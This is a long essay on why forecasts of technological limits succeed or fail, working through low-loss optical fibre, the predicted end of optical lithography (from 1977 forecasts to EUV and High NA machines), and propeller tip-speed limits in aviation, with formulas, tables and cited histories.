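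Bell Labs tried guiding light with lenses made of gas, but could not insulate them well enough while keeping the gas in the right shape. STL tried guiding light along a thin film, but the light escaped at bends. Meanwhile, telephone companies were investing heavily in a rival technology, hollow metal pipes that carried very short microwaves, and most people expected the pipes to win.

Glass fibres could already guide light round bends. Rosenberg notes that their first significant use, in the early 1960s, was in medicine, to look inside the digestive tract. A fibre for that purpose needs to be only a metre or so long, but glass absorbed far too much light for use over longer distances.

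### How clear glass could be

Engineers measure this loss in decibels per kilometre (dB/km). If a fibre loses α decibels per kilometre, the share of the light left after L kilometres is

10<sup>−αL/10</sup>

At 20 dB/km, 1 percent (10<sup>−2</sup>) of the light remains after one kilometre. This signal is weak, but a detector can still pick it up and an amplifier can restore it. At 1,000 dB/km, the fraction is 10<sup>−100</sup>, so no light arrives.

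| Glass | Loss (dB/km) | Light left after 1 km | Distance at which 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fibre, early 1960s | about 1,000 | effectively none | 20 m |
| Clearest glass in 1966, according to Kao | 200 | effectively none | 100 m |
| Kao and Hockham's target | 20 | 1% | 1 km |
| Corning's fibre, 1970 | 17 | 2% | 1.2 km |
| Corning's fibre, 1972 | 4 | 40% | 5 km |
| Best fibre, 1979 | 0.2 | 95% | 100 km |

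The first figure in the table is inferred from Quality Magazine's *CCD inventors awarded Nobel Prize*, which reports that fibres of the 1960s could transmit light over only 20 metres. A loss of 1,000 dB/km leaves 1 percent of the light at that distance. Such a fibre would still pass about 79 percent over one metre, so it suited doctors well.

Even the 200 dB/km glass looked hopeless. A one-milliwatt red laser emits about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> photons a second, but only one photon roughly every nine hours would get through a kilometre of this glass. Kao still thought glass could be good enough, and he and his colleague George Hockham published the argument in July 1966 in *Dielectric-fibre surface waveguides for optical frequencies*.

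They asked what caused the loss. Glass loses light in three ways:

- The material itself absorbs some wavelengths, mainly in the infrared.
- Impurities absorb light.
- Tiny irregularities in the glass scatter it.

Kao and Hockham concluded that impurities, chiefly iron, caused most of the loss. Loss from scattering alone could be as low as 1 dB/km. They predicted that reducing the iron to one part per million would lower the total to about 20 dB/km for red light. They called the problem "difficult but not impossible to solve" and noted that the loss figure they needed was far above the minimum set by fundamental mechanisms.

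The loss in decibels from an impurity is roughly proportional to its concentration. Going from 200 to 20 dB/km therefore requires reducing impurities such as iron about tenfold. That reduction multiplies the light that survives a kilometre by 10<sup>18</sup>, so the task would have seemed absurd to anyone who looked at how much light came out. Nobody had tried to make glass that pure, since ordinary glass was already clear enough for windows.

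According to The Register (2016), Rudolf Kompfner at Bell Labs also knew that impurities were the problem, but he continued with hollow waveguides after finding that the best available glass lost thousands of decibels per kilometre. (This is well above Kao's figure of 200, and the two accounts may refer to different samples.) Kao instead judged by the glass that chemistry and physics allowed. Many others sided with Kompfner at first. Kao recalls experts who called the materials problem insurmountable, though the British Post Office and the Ministry of Defence started research programmes almost at once.

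To persuade the sceptics, Kao's team had to measure very small losses. They could get pure samples only about 20 centimetres long, and at 20 dB/km a piece that long absorbs about 0.1 percent of the light. A speck of dirt could absorb as much. Existing instruments could not detect losses below about 43 dB/km, so the team built their own, which could eventually detect losses as low as 4.3 dB/km. In papers published in 1968 and 1969, they reported that a sample of fused quartz lost only 5 dB/km at a wavelength of 0.85 microns, close to that of the small semiconductor lasers then under development. That loss was a quarter of the 1966 target, and nobody had yet made a low-loss fibre.

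Corning, an American glass company, made the fibre. Robert Maurer's group there cut signal loss to 17 dB/km in 1970 with a core of silica containing a little titanium, and to 4 dB/km two years later by replacing the titanium with germanium. Loss was down to 0.2 dB/km by 1979, according to The Register.

That last figure is below the 1 dB/km that Kao and Hockham had given for scattering because engineers had moved from red light to infrared. Scattering falls with the fourth power of the wavelength, so doubling the wavelength cuts it by a factor of 16. As with the steam engine and its boiler temperature, the limit was real but depended on a quantity that designers could change. They can't lengthen the wavelength indefinitely, because the glass itself absorbs light further into the infrared.

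According to Rosenberg, the best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once. The first fibre-optic one, laid in 1988, could carry 40,000, and those of the early 1990s nearly 1.5 million. In a press release of January 1966, reproduced in Optical Fibre History's *How the fibre communications revolution began*, STL's parent company claimed a capacity of over 200,000 telephone channels for its short experimental fibres and forecast a single undersea cable between Europe and the Americas. That forecast came true, but the first such cable took 22 years and carried a fifth of that number of channels.

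### Why people miss uses

Rosenberg uses the laser to support a general explanation of why people fail to foresee what an invention will do. One reason is that inventions usually start out primitive. The most important uses often depend on years of improvement, and someone looking at the first version sees only its faults.

Inventions also depend on other inventions. The lawyers at Bell Labs would have needed some idea of what glass fibre could become to see why the laser mattered to telephony. Rosenberg observes that even in 1981, an otherwise excellent book on the telecommunications industry did not mention fibre optics. He adds that an invention can create demand for the technology it lacks. In *Radical Innovations*, a later essay published by BBVA OpenMind, he describes how the laser revived optics as a research field because the work now promised large profits. The historian Thomas Hughes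 calls a part that holds back the rest of a system a "reverse salient", and the Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* (1996) explains that inventors tend to concentrate on such parts. Glass fits this description well. A limit that depends on a missing part is therefore less likely to last than it seems, because everyone who would profit from removing the limit has a reason to look for the part.

Finally, people tend to see a new invention as an addition to the system they already have. In the 1830s and 1840s, they thought of railways as feeders for canals, useful where the ground was too steep for a canal. Rosenberg's main example is radio. Marconi saw it as a way of sending private messages where no wire could go. In 1915 J. J. Carty, chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company, said he expected the wireless telephone to reach inaccessible places and to act mainly as an extension of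 the wire network.

Anybody with a receiver can listen in on a radio transmission, which is a defect for someone who wants a private telegraph but is exactly what a broadcaster needs. Seeing it as an advantage took a different idea of what people might want. One man who later became a leader of the broadcasting industry could at first think of only one regular use for radio, Sunday sermons, because only preachers regularly addressed a mass audience. David Sarnoff, who later led the radio company RCA, imagined music and news in every home.

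Primitive equipment also limited early radio. Marconi's first transmitters could send only the dots and dashes of Morse code. An engineer in 1900 would have been right that they could not broadcast a concert, but wrong to conclude that radio never could.

### From missed uses to false limits

Two of Rosenberg's reasons, primitive designs and missing complementary inventions, also help explain why some claimed limits fail. His other reason, that people see an invention as an addition to an old system, is less relevant because it affects what they want from the invention more than what they think it can do. None of the three is a reason to doubt a limit that rests on physical law.

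In this case, the basis for a limit was a better guide to whether it would last than how confident anyone was in it, though these are only a few claims about one technology. The limit based on the glass available in 1966 was overcome within four years. The ammonia maser never became a good carrier, and air still disturbs laser beams, so engineers used other devices and other media instead. Scattering still limits fibre at any given wavelength.

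Kao also mentions a supposed limit on the capacity of fibre. Between 1982 and 1985, ten research organisations worked towards sending a trillion bits a second, about 1,000 times the best rate of the time. He says people considered this impossible, but by 2009 a single fibre could carry tens of trillions of bits a second. This isn't a good example of a false ceiling, because he doesn't say who called it impossible or why.

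Rosenberg's account is also weak as a guide to limits because it works much better in hindsight. Once fibre existed, anyone could see that the laser had needed it. In 1960 the missing part might equally have been a gas lens, or there might have been no solution. Kao and Hockham's approach was more useful. They worked out the figure the network needed, compared it with the lowest figure that physics allowed, and identified the cause of the difference.

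Two economists raised related doubts in their 1996 comments on Rosenberg's paper. Luc Soete asked whether historians pick technologies because their effects surprised people, the same flaw that spoils lists of failed predictions. Joel Mokyr agreed that no one can predict which inventions will succeed, but he thought that some negative predictions are safe. He wrote, for example, that a mutant insect weighing 300 pounds would not survive. On this view, someone who cannot predict a technology's uses may still be right about something it will never do.

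### Uses that people expected

People also expected uses of the laser that never arrived, most clearly the hollow light pipe, which was meant to carry telephone calls on laser beams without glass. Bell Labs did not start a fibre programme until 1969, and it kept working on light pipes until 1972, two years after Corning's fibre. Its researchers were right that light would carry telephone calls, but they chose the wrong medium. The rival microwave pipes lasted until 1975.

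Newspapers expected the laser to become a weapon. Reporters asked about death rays at Maiman's press conference in 1960, and Bell Labs coached its staff to deflect the question. Donald Nelson deflected it at a press conference before a lecture in Detroit in March 1961, but the next day's *Detroit News* put the death ray first in its list of applications. Schawlow began showing audiences a slide of a knight in shining armour as a possible countermeasure. Laser weapons took much longer to develop than the headlines suggested. An April 1996 *New York Times* article, quoted by Rosenberg, reported on a portable laser for removing graffiti and credited the Lawrence Livermore laboratory with lasers powerful enough to shoot down missiles.

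## Optical lithography and its predicted end

Chipmakers use optical lithography to print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Unlike the laser, it has had the same purpose since the 1960s. From 1977 onwards, experts predicted that it would soon reach a limit. They calculated that limit from a sound formula, but by 2010 machines were printing features nearly 40 times smaller than the predicted limit.

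### How light prints a circuit

A chipmaker coats a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. A machine shines light through a mask, a template of the pattern, and lenses or mirrors project the image onto the wafer. The light changes the resist where it lands, so the chipmaker can strip those parts away and use what remains as a stencil for the next step. The chipmaker repeats the process for each layer of the circuit, up to 20 times for early 1990s chips, and each layer has to line up precisely with the one below.

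Smaller circuits run faster and cooler, so the main measure of a lithography machine is the size of the smallest feature it can print. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reports that machines of the late 1960s cost a few thousand dollars and printed features 10 to 15 microns wide (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre, or 1,000 nanometres). By 1994 a machine cost two to three million dollars and printed lines well under a micron wide.

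Light spreads out as it passes through a lens, which blurs fine detail. Engineers estimate the smallest feature with a formula based on Lord Rayleigh's work on telescopes:

resolution = k<sub>1</sub> × λ / NA

A smaller resolution is better here. λ is the wavelength of the light. The numerical aperture, NA, measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses on the wafer. It equals n × sin θ, where θ is the angle between the cone's central axis and its edge, and n is the refractive index of the medium between the lens and the wafer, which is 1 for air. The factor k<sub>1</sub> covers everything else that affects the image, including the resist, the mask and how the light strikes the mask.

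A second formula gives the depth of focus, which is how far the wafer's surface can lie above or below the ideal plane before the image blurs:

depth of focus = k<sub>2</sub> × λ / NA<sup>2</sup>

Henderson takes k<sub>2</sub> to be 0.5. Halving the wavelength halves both the smallest printable line width and the depth of focus. Doubling the aperture also halves the line width, but it cuts the depth of focus to a quarter, so a bigger lens looked like the worse way to print finer lines.

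### The forecast of the late 1970s

Rebecca Henderson, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected cost and sales data for every project to develop a lithography machine between 1962 and 1986. She interviewed more than 100 people in 1987 and 1988, then sent them her draft histories to correct. She used this material to reconstruct how experts had calculated that optical lithography would end.

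In 1977 they took k<sub>1</sub> to be about 1 and believed that the aperture could not go much above 0.167. The machines of the time used light of 436 nanometres, the "g-line" of a mercury lamp. Experts thought it would be difficult to use anything shorter than 240 nanometres. This gives:

- machines of the time: 1 × 436 / 0.167 ≈ 2,600 nanometres, or 2.6 microns
- the expected limit: 1 × 240 / 0.167 ≈ 1,440 nanometres, or 1.44 microns

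Henderson calls the 240-nanometre light the "i-line", which must be a slip. *Light and lasers*, an explainer from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the lithography machine market, gives the i-line as 365 nanometres. With that wavelength, the expected limit would have been 2.2 microns. She probably meant 240 nanometres, since she uses that figure again in later calculations.

The aperture of 0.167 had two separate justifications. Most machines sold between 1974 and 1980 scanned the image across the wafer with mirrors, and it was very hard to build such a system with a larger aperture. Chipmakers also wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution, to allow for error. Dividing the second formula by the first gives:

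depth of focus / resolution = k<sub>2</sub> / (k<sub>1</sub> × NA) = 0.5 / NA

For this ratio to be at least 3, the aperture can be at most 0.5 / 3, or 0.167, which Henderson rounds to 0.170. The wavelength cancels out, so a different lamp would not have helped. The number must have looked very reliable because two arguments led to it, although one was about the mirrors in a particular kind of machine and the other was about what customers wanted.

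Experts concluded that X-rays or electron beams, which have far shorter wavelengths, would replace optical lithography before the end of the 1980s. In 1982 the trade magazine *Semiconductor International* ran an article titled "X-Ray Lithography: Optical's Heir".

### How the fixed numbers moved

In 1978, a year after the first confident forecasts, manufacturers introduced machines that focused the light through glass lenses instead of mirrors. By 1980 it was clear that chipmakers would buy them. Nikon and Canon, two Japanese companies with long experience in optics, entered the industry in the early 1980s. They made lenses with apertures that had seemed unthinkable five years before, although experts had considered lens-making a mature science.

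Those lenses would have been useless if chipmakers had still needed a 3:1 ratio of depth of focus to resolution. But as the machines neared their supposed limit, chipmakers worked harder to cope with a shallow focus, and by the early 1990s the best of them needed a ratio of only about 1:1. With that ratio, the same calculation allows an aperture of 0.5. At 240 nanometres, this reduces the depth of focus from 4.3 microns to about half a micron, which makes it much harder to keep the wafer in focus.

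Better resists and tighter process control also lowered k<sub>1</sub> from 1 to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 under more controlled conditions. This improved resolution without reducing the depth of focus, though Brueck (2004) notes in *Optical litho* that a lower k<sub>1</sub> leaves less room for variation in the exposure.

The table puts these changes into the resolution formula, together with the later ones described below.

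| Case | k<sub>1</sub> | Wavelength (nm) | NA | Resolution (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of the late 1970s | 1 | 436 | 0.167 | 2,600 |
| Limit expected in the late 1970s | 1 | 240 | 0.167 | 1,440 |
| Larger lens | 1 | 240 | 0.5 | 480 |
| Larger lens, better resist, factory | 0.8 | 240 | 0.5 | 380 |
| Larger lens, better resist, controlled conditions | 0.5 | 240 | 0.5 | 240 |
| Water immersion, about 2010 | 0.27 | 193 | 1.35 | 39 |
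| Lowest possible with water immersion | 0.25 | 193 | 1.35 | 36 |
| Extreme ultraviolet | 0.32 | 13.5 | 0.33 | 13 |

The i-line machines are a clearer test because their wavelength stayed at 365 nanometres. With the aperture and k<sub>1</sub> values of 1977, they could not have printed anything smaller than 2.2 microns. ASML's i-line machines eventually reached 0.22 microns, entirely through changes to those two values.

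Henderson argued against a popular theory that each technology has a life cycle and that physics can be used to predict its old age. Richard Foster had written in 1986 that the wind sets a maximum speed for sailing ships however much builders refine them, and Edward Constant had described engineers making similar predictions about piston engines in aircraft. Henderson answered that a technology's limits also depend on its components, on complementary technologies such as resists, and on what its users will put up with. After years of small improvements to one design, people in the industry had stopped noticing their assumptions about these factors. This led, in her words, to "levels of current performance being mistaken for absolute limits".

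She adds that a correct forecast would have proved less than it seemed to. If X-rays had taken over in the 1980s, historians could have told a simple story in which wavelengths got shorter until optical lithography reached its limit, and nobody would have asked about the lenses. Such a forecast can also come true because companies believe it and stop paying for better lenses.

Her account of the forecast is convincing, because anyone can check the arithmetic and each of the three inputs has a documented history. Her broader conclusion, that limits derived from a technology's internal logic are probably misleading, goes further than one case allows. She chose optical lithography because it had lasted unexpectedly long, and a technology that had failed when predicted would not have supported the same conclusion. She also attributes the forecasts to industry experts in general without naming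 any, and she interviewed people about ten years after the first forecasts, when everyone knew the forecasts had been wrong.

### The next limit, and water

Henderson reports that by 1994 experts had revised the limit to about 0.2 microns (200 nanometres). At the pace of the time, that meant another technology would take over the most advanced chips within three or four years. Lasers soon replaced mercury lamps. According to ASML, machines with 248-nanometre krypton-fluoride lasers have since printed features of 80 nanometres, and those with 193-nanometre argon-fluoride lasers have printed features of 38 nanometres. The 1994 limit was therefore about five times too high, and another technology took over 25 years later and only for some layers.

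Shortening the wavelength further proved very difficult. Mordechai Rothschild of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory recalls in Optics & Photonics News (2010) that from 1997 to 2003 the industry's preferred plan was to go from 193 to 157 nanometres. Lenses for 157-nanometre light needed large, almost perfect crystals of calcium fluoride, which cost too much to grow. Researchers also briefly tried 121.6 nanometres, but they lacked powerful light sources and transparent lens materials.

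Engineers instead put water between the lens and the wafer. In air, the aperture can't exceed 1, because sin θ can't. Water has a refractive index of 1.44 for this light, and it raised the aperture to 1.35. Equivalently, water shortens the light's wavelength from 193 nanometres to 134, so it improved resolution more than the 157-nanometre laser would have in air.

Rothschild quotes an expert who said in 2002 that optical lithography would not reach the 45-nanometre generation of chips "without some invention that significantly changes the way optical lithography is practiced". By 2010 manufacturers were making such chips with light. Rothschild presents this as a failed forecast, but the expert had stated a condition, and immersion lithography, which people had considered impractical until a few years before, was arguably such an invention. The statement wasn't false, though it was poor guidance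 for anyone deciding whether to abandon light.

Some predictions were too optimistic. After water immersion worked, liquids with a higher refractive index seemed the natural next step. Chemists found transparent ones with an index of about 1.65, but the gain was too small to justify the cost.

In Rothschild's figures, k<sub>1</sub> also falls to 0.27 by 2010, very close to its physical minimum of 0.25. A pattern of evenly spaced lines splits light into several beams, which spread further apart as the lines get finer. The lens must collect at least two of these beams to form an image. The finest lines it can image are those whose two beams pass through opposite edges of the lens, and their centre-to-centre spacing is λ / (2 × NA). Each line is half as wide as that spacing, or 0.25 × λ / NA, so k<sub>1</sub> is 0.25. For water immersion, the finest possible resolution is therefore 0.25 × 193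 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres.

That is 40 times smaller than the 1977 limit. The larger aperture accounts for a factor of 8, the lower k<sub>1</sub> for a factor of 4, and the shorter wavelength for a factor of 1.2. Experts in the 1970s had worried most about the wavelength and were nearly right about it, but they were wrong about the aperture and k<sub>1</sub>, which they had taken for granted.

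### Printing a pattern in two halves

The floor of 0.25 applies to the spacing of lines in a single exposure, but a chipmaker can expose the wafer more than once. Brueck, a supporter of optical lithography, explained that overexposing the resist or thinning it afterwards can make a single line much narrower than the gap beside it. A chipmaker could print lines 22 nanometres wide at a spacing of 90, store that pattern in a layer on the wafer, and then print a second set of lines in the gaps. The finished pattern would have a spacing of 45 nanometres, although each exposure had a spacing of 90.

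Another method needs only one exposure. The chipmaker deposits material on both sides of each printed line and uses these sidewalls as the pattern, so each line becomes two. Rothschild reports that this achieved an effective k<sub>1</sub> of 0.15 from an exposure at 0.30.

Brueck concluded that optical lithography had "no fundamental limits". He was right in the sense that no physical law forbids a third or fourth exposure, but he admitted that using two would make the lithography step two or three times as expensive, and that they would have to align to within about a nanometre. He considered the choice of technology an economic decision. Bell Labs' *Limits of Lithography* (2001) had already argued that rivals failed because improving the existing technology a little more was always cheaper, and that this might eventually stop being true.

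Flagello wrote in *Forecasting Optical Lithography* that factories were using immersion machines to print features about 10 nanometres wide, one twentieth of the wavelength of the light. "Nobody predicted this", he added. But Pease (2005) had said in *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it* that novel techniques and massive computation could extend optical lithography to 10-nanometre features. Flagello worked for Nikon, which sells immersion machines, but the achievement is not in doubt.

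The expense eventually became a serious problem. For the "7-nanometre" generation (by then a trade name, not a measurement of anything on the chip), immersion could require up to 34 patterning steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Extreme ultraviolet light could do the same work in nine. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has made chips of this generation for Huawei with immersion alone, so the method was physically possible but slow and expensive.

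### Extreme ultraviolet light

Extreme ultraviolet light, or EUV, has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, one fourteenth of the argon-fluoride laser's. Glass absorbs it, so the machines use mirrors. To make the light, ASML fires droplets of molten tin, about 25 microns across, through a chamber at 70 metres a second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet and a stronger one turns it into a plasma that gives off the light. This happens 50,000 times a second.

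Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in Japan in the mid-1980s, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), an ASML company history. The industry once expected to use EUV for 45-nanometre chips, but by 2010 it was making them without it. In October 2019 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced that its first EUV chips, in volume production since the second quarter, were reaching customers in large numbers (TSMC, 2019). *TSMC's first EUV process reaches high-volume status* (van Gerven) noted that the company used EUV for only a few critical layers. Samsung already had phones on sale with its own EUV chips.

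Chipmakers still do most of their printing with older light sources than EUV. Tom's Hardware reports that even in TSMC's 3-nanometre generation, EUV machines print only a handful of layers and immersion machines print the majority. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), ASML sold 17 EUV machines, 85 machines with deep-ultraviolet lasers (45 of them for immersion) and 19 i-line machines in the third quarter of 2026. The 17 EUV machines brought in €4.1 billion, nearly as much as the €4.3 billion from the other 104 machines.

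The next step repeats the trade-off of the 1970s. ASML's "High NA" machines keep the wavelength and raise the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. The first formula gives features that are 40 percent smaller, and The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA* reports the same improvement. The second formula gives a depth of focus that is 36 percent of its former value. A machine costs about $400 million, twice the price of an ordinary EUV machine, and TSMC for some time questioned whether it was worth it.

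In July 2026 Intel became the first company to ship a mass-produced processor with some layers printed by High NA EUV lithography, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). By September Intel had processed more than a million wafers on High NA machines. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to start using them in production in 2028, and TSMC in 2030.

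### Whether the forecasters were wrong

The forecasts of 1977 and 1994 were plainly wrong about what light could print and by what date. Redesigned lenses and better resists overcame both predicted limits, and the lenses that did most to disprove the 1977 forecast went on sale within a year of it.

The formula itself has held, but the experts were wrong about when a much shorter wavelength would take over and at what size. They missed the size by a factor of 40 and the date by about 30 years. No projection machine has printed evenly spaced lines in a single exposure below a k<sub>1</sub> of 0.25, and multiple exposures produce finer patterns without any single exposure going below that limit. A much shorter wavelength did eventually take over the finest layers, as the experts had predicted, but without the size and date their forecast amounts to the undisputed claim that shorter wavelengths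 print finer lines.

Whether optical lithography has ended at all depends partly on how one classifies EUV. EUV obeys the same two formulas and projects a mask onto resist, so it could count as a later form of optical lithography, which would then still do all the printing. Pease instead classed it as a form of X-ray lithography, and by that definition the successor announced in 1982 has taken over part of the printing.

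In 2005, Pease saw no prospect of anything displacing optical lithography within a decade. He called it irrational to keep working on EUV, arguing that a new technology has to be ten times better than the old one to replace it. His ten-year forecast was right, but EUV's later success counts against his advice, except for investors who needed a return on their money by 2015.

### What the belief cost

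Henderson reports that IBM alone had invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography by 1994, but the technology had not displaced optical lithography. Several other chipmakers ran X-ray or electron-beam programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, mainly because these methods offered finer resolution. But both were slower than optical lithography, and X-ray sources were almost prohibitively expensive. X-rays also required a new kind of mask because they pass straight through ordinary ones. An optical mask is typically five times the size of the pattern it prints, and a lens shrinks the image. An X-ray mask had to be the same size as the pattern, which made it fragile and hard to produce accurately.

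Optical lithography also kept improving while engineers worked on these problems. The first X-ray machines aimed at features of 1 to 1.5 microns, which would have beaten or matched the supposed optical limit of 1.44 microns. By 1994 they had to reach about 0.1 microns to be worth buying. Developing a rival to beat a fixed limit takes much less money than developing one to beat a technology that keeps improving, so the mistaken forecast made X-ray lithography look cheaper as well as more necessary.

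Some of IBM's billion may have been justified. A company that depends on shrinking circuits has good reason to pay for an alternative in case the current method fails, and Henderson doesn't estimate how much IBM would have spent if it had expected optical lithography to last. EUV was a similar bet on a shorter wavelength. It took over 30 years and billions of dollars to reach mass production, and ASML now has no competitor in EUV.

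X-ray lithography has attracted new investment. Howells (2026), in *Could X-ray lithography disrupt the economics of advanced chip manufacturing?*, describes Substrate, an American start-up that wants to make chips using X-rays from a compact particle accelerator. The company claims to have printed 12-nanometre features. Ordinary EUV machines already print 13-nanometre features in a single exposure, and High NA machines should reach about 8 nanometres.

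## Propellers and gas turbines in aircraft

Between the world wars, many aircraft engineers expected propellers to lose efficiency once the blade tips neared the speed of sound, and thought gas turbines were too heavy to fly. The first limit still holds for ordinary propellers, but the second had failed by August 1939, when a German aircraft flew on a gas turbine. The lithography forecasters had combined a sound formula with numbers that engineers could change. In aviation, the propeller limit depended mostly on a sound formula, while the turbine limit depended mostly on changeable numbers.

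### Air at the tip of a blade

A propeller blade is a small wing that moves in a circle and pushes air backwards. Its efficiency is the share of the engine's power that goes into moving the aircraft:

efficiency = thrust × forward speed / engine power

Pressure changes travel through air at the speed of sound, so the air ahead of a slow blade starts to move aside before the blade arrives. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission explains that the pressure pulses in front of an aircraft crowd together as it speeds up, and merge into a shock wave when it reaches the speed of sound. Shock waves also form on a propeller blade, slightly before the blade itself reaches the speed of sound, because air speeds up as it passes over the blade's curved surface. Behind the shock, the air tends to break away from the blade, drag rises and lift falls, so the engine works harder for less thrust.

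The tip is the fastest part of the blade, since it goes round and forwards at once. For a propeller of diameter D that turns n times a second on an aircraft flying at speed v:

tip speed = √((π × D × n)<sup>2</sup> + v<sup>2</sup>)

The tips of a propeller 3.4 metres across, turning at 1,400 revolutions per minute (23.3 per second), move at 249 metres per second from rotation alone. If the aircraft is flying at 200 metres per second (720 km/h), the forward motion raises their speed to about 319. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second at sea level and about 295 in the cold air at 11 kilometres, so the tips move at Mach 0.94 (0.94 times the speed of sound) at sea level and Mach 1.08 at 11 kilometres.

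Both figures are too high for an ordinary blade. Becker (1980), in *The High-Speed Frontier*, describes decades of propeller tests by the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, some of which he worked on. In these tests, efficiency consistently began to drop at tip Mach numbers of about 0.9.

A designer can turn the propeller more slowly. At 1,000 revolutions per minute, the tip in the example would stay just under Mach 0.91 even at 11 kilometres. In the Second World War, the designers of the American B-29 bomber geared its 16-foot propellers down to a third of the engine's speed, according to the magazine Time. But the formula shows that the tip always moves at least as fast as the aircraft, so an aircraft flying at Mach 0.91 would have its propeller tips at the threshold even if the propeller weren't turning.

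*Air Reactions to Objects Moving at Rates Above the Velocity of Sound* describes a general "tradition" among engineers of a stronger limit, in which propellers met a physical barrier at the speed of sound, much as ships' propellers do when bubbles form around them. The paper, which covers projectiles as well as propellers, disputes this. The later tests supported the paper's view, showing a loss of efficiency that depended heavily on the blade.

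### Thinner blades

In *Propeller-Design Problems of High-Speed Airplanes*, Dickinson estimated the loss in efficiency from existing measurements of wing sections at high speed. He concluded that efficiencies much above 40 percent did not appear possible beyond 500 miles per hour (805 km/h) at 20,000 feet. He assumed that blades could not be made radically thinner, and warned that his conclusion might be wrong because nobody had yet checked whether the measurements applied to propellers.

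He was right to be cautious on both points. From December 1941, NACA engineers tested improved propellers in a wind tunnel and kept efficiency at 85 to 90 percent up to 500 miles per hour. They had thinned the blades to about 4 percent of their width near the tip, covered the thick roots with a large nose cone and set the blades at a steep angle so that they could turn slowly. The wing-section measurements had also been too pessimistic. Air can flow around the end of a blade as well as over it, so the losses at the tip began at a Mach number 0.05 to 0.10 higher than the measurements implied. (The comparison with Dickinson isn't exact, because 500 miles per hour is a higher Mach number in the cold air at 20,000 feet than at sea level.)

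Steeper blades and slower rotation helped up to a flight speed of about Mach 0.85. Beyond Mach 0.9, the engineers got better results with the opposite approach, letting almost the whole blade move faster than sound and making it extremely thin to reduce the losses. Sweeping the blades back delayed the losses by only about a quarter as much as simple theory had predicted, and a slightly thinner straight blade always performed as well with less stress.

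| Propeller | Flight speed | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Dickinson's estimate for blades of the time | above 500 mph at 20,000 ft | about 40% |
| Improved blades, wind tunnel | up to 500 mph | 85–90% |
| Very thin "supersonic" blades, wind tunnel | Mach 0.9 | 75–80% |
| Very thin "supersonic" blades, wind tunnel | Mach 1 | up to 75% |
| Very thin "supersonic" blade, in flight | Mach 0.95 | up to 80% |

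The flight test used the XF-88B, a jet fighter with a propeller added to its nose, so the propeller didn't have to bring the aircraft to that speed by itself. Dickinson's figure of 40 percent therefore failed through the condition he had stated. The underlying limit still held in a milder form, since even the best blades lost some efficiency as they went through the speed of sound.

By then hardly anyone wanted a high-speed propeller. T. B. Rhines of Hamilton Standard, a propeller maker, complained in 1949 that people in the aircraft industry implied that "even if the [high-speed] propeller is good it is not wanted". NACA had already disbanded its propeller subcommittee when it analysed the flight results in 1957. It mentioned them in its last annual report, under "Low-Speed Aerodynamics".

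### The piston-engine record

On 26 April 1939, a German Messerschmitt Me 209 with a piston engine set a speed record of about 756 km/h. The fastest piston-engined aircraft today is Voodoo, a heavily modified P-51 Mustang built in 1944. According to Guinness World Records' *Fastest aircraft, piston-engined*, Steven Hinton flew it over a three-kilometre course in Idaho on 2 September 2017 at an average of 855.59 km/h. That is about 70 percent of the speed of sound at sea level, and only 13 percent faster than the Messerschmitt flew 78 years earlier.

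Lyle Shelton had averaged 850.24 km/h in 1989, but the sport's governing body later changed its rules and retired his record. Hinton easily beat the official record that replaced it, 511 km/h, but missed the 1 percent margin he would have needed to beat Shelton's old mark officially, according to Flying's *P-51 Voodoo Becomes Fastest Piston in the World*. His first pass was faster than his average, at 554.69 miles per hour (about 893 km/h), according to Smithsonian magazine's *World’s Fastest Piston-Power Airplane*, but the record is based on the average.

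These numbers fit the tip-speed limit, but they are weaker evidence for it than the wind-tunnel tests. Drag grows roughly with the square of speed and the power needed with the cube, so flying the same airframe 13 percent faster takes about 45 percent more power. A piston engine that powerful is heavy and hard to cool. Air forces also stopped paying for faster piston-engined fighters once they had jets, which left the record to racing teams with old airframes. Propeller aircraft might have gone faster with continued funding.

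Turboprops suggest that it would have. A turboprop turns its propeller with a gas turbine, which produces much more power for its weight than a piston engine. The Soviet Tupolev Tu-95 bomber, the fastest propeller-driven aircraft in standard production, can cruise at up to 925 km/h, or Mach 0.82. At that speed and at high altitude, its blade tips would stay below Mach 0.91 only if they rotated at less than about 116 metres per second, less than half the figure in the earlier example. The tips almost certainly go faster than that, so the propellers lose efficiency, but the engines have enough power to make up for it. The Tu-95 is a partial exception, because it still flies slower than sound.

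High oil prices later revived interest in fast propellers. Mikkelson, Blaha and colleagues at NASA reported studies in which an advanced turboprop could cut an airliner's fuel use by 14 to 40 percent. To compete with jets, it would have to remain highly efficient at Mach 0.8 and above 30,000 feet. *The NASA high-speed turboprop program* describes an effort to develop aircraft that would fly at Mach 0.7 to 0.8 and use up to 30 percent less fuel. Both proposals accepted that propellers were suited to flight below the speed of sound. The problem Rhines described had been partly due to cheap fuel.

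### Presumptive anomaly

In the mid-1930s propellers worked very well, and no aircraft in service had run into a serious problem with them. But theory predicted trouble at the higher speeds that designers hoped to reach next. The historian Edward Constant calls this a "presumptive anomaly", a case where theory predicts that a system will fail under future conditions, or that a different kind of system would do much better, before the existing system has failed.

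At the Volta Congress in Rome in 1935, leading aerodynamicists seriously discussed flight at or above the speed of sound, and Adolf Busemann, a German, suggested that swept-back wings would help. According to *Engines and Innovation* (NASA, 2023), a history of NASA's Cleveland engine laboratory, engine manufacturers took no notice, although a propeller could never have driven an aircraft to such speeds. Hans von Ohain, one of the two inventors of the jet engine, later said that the conference "should have scared the hell out of them".

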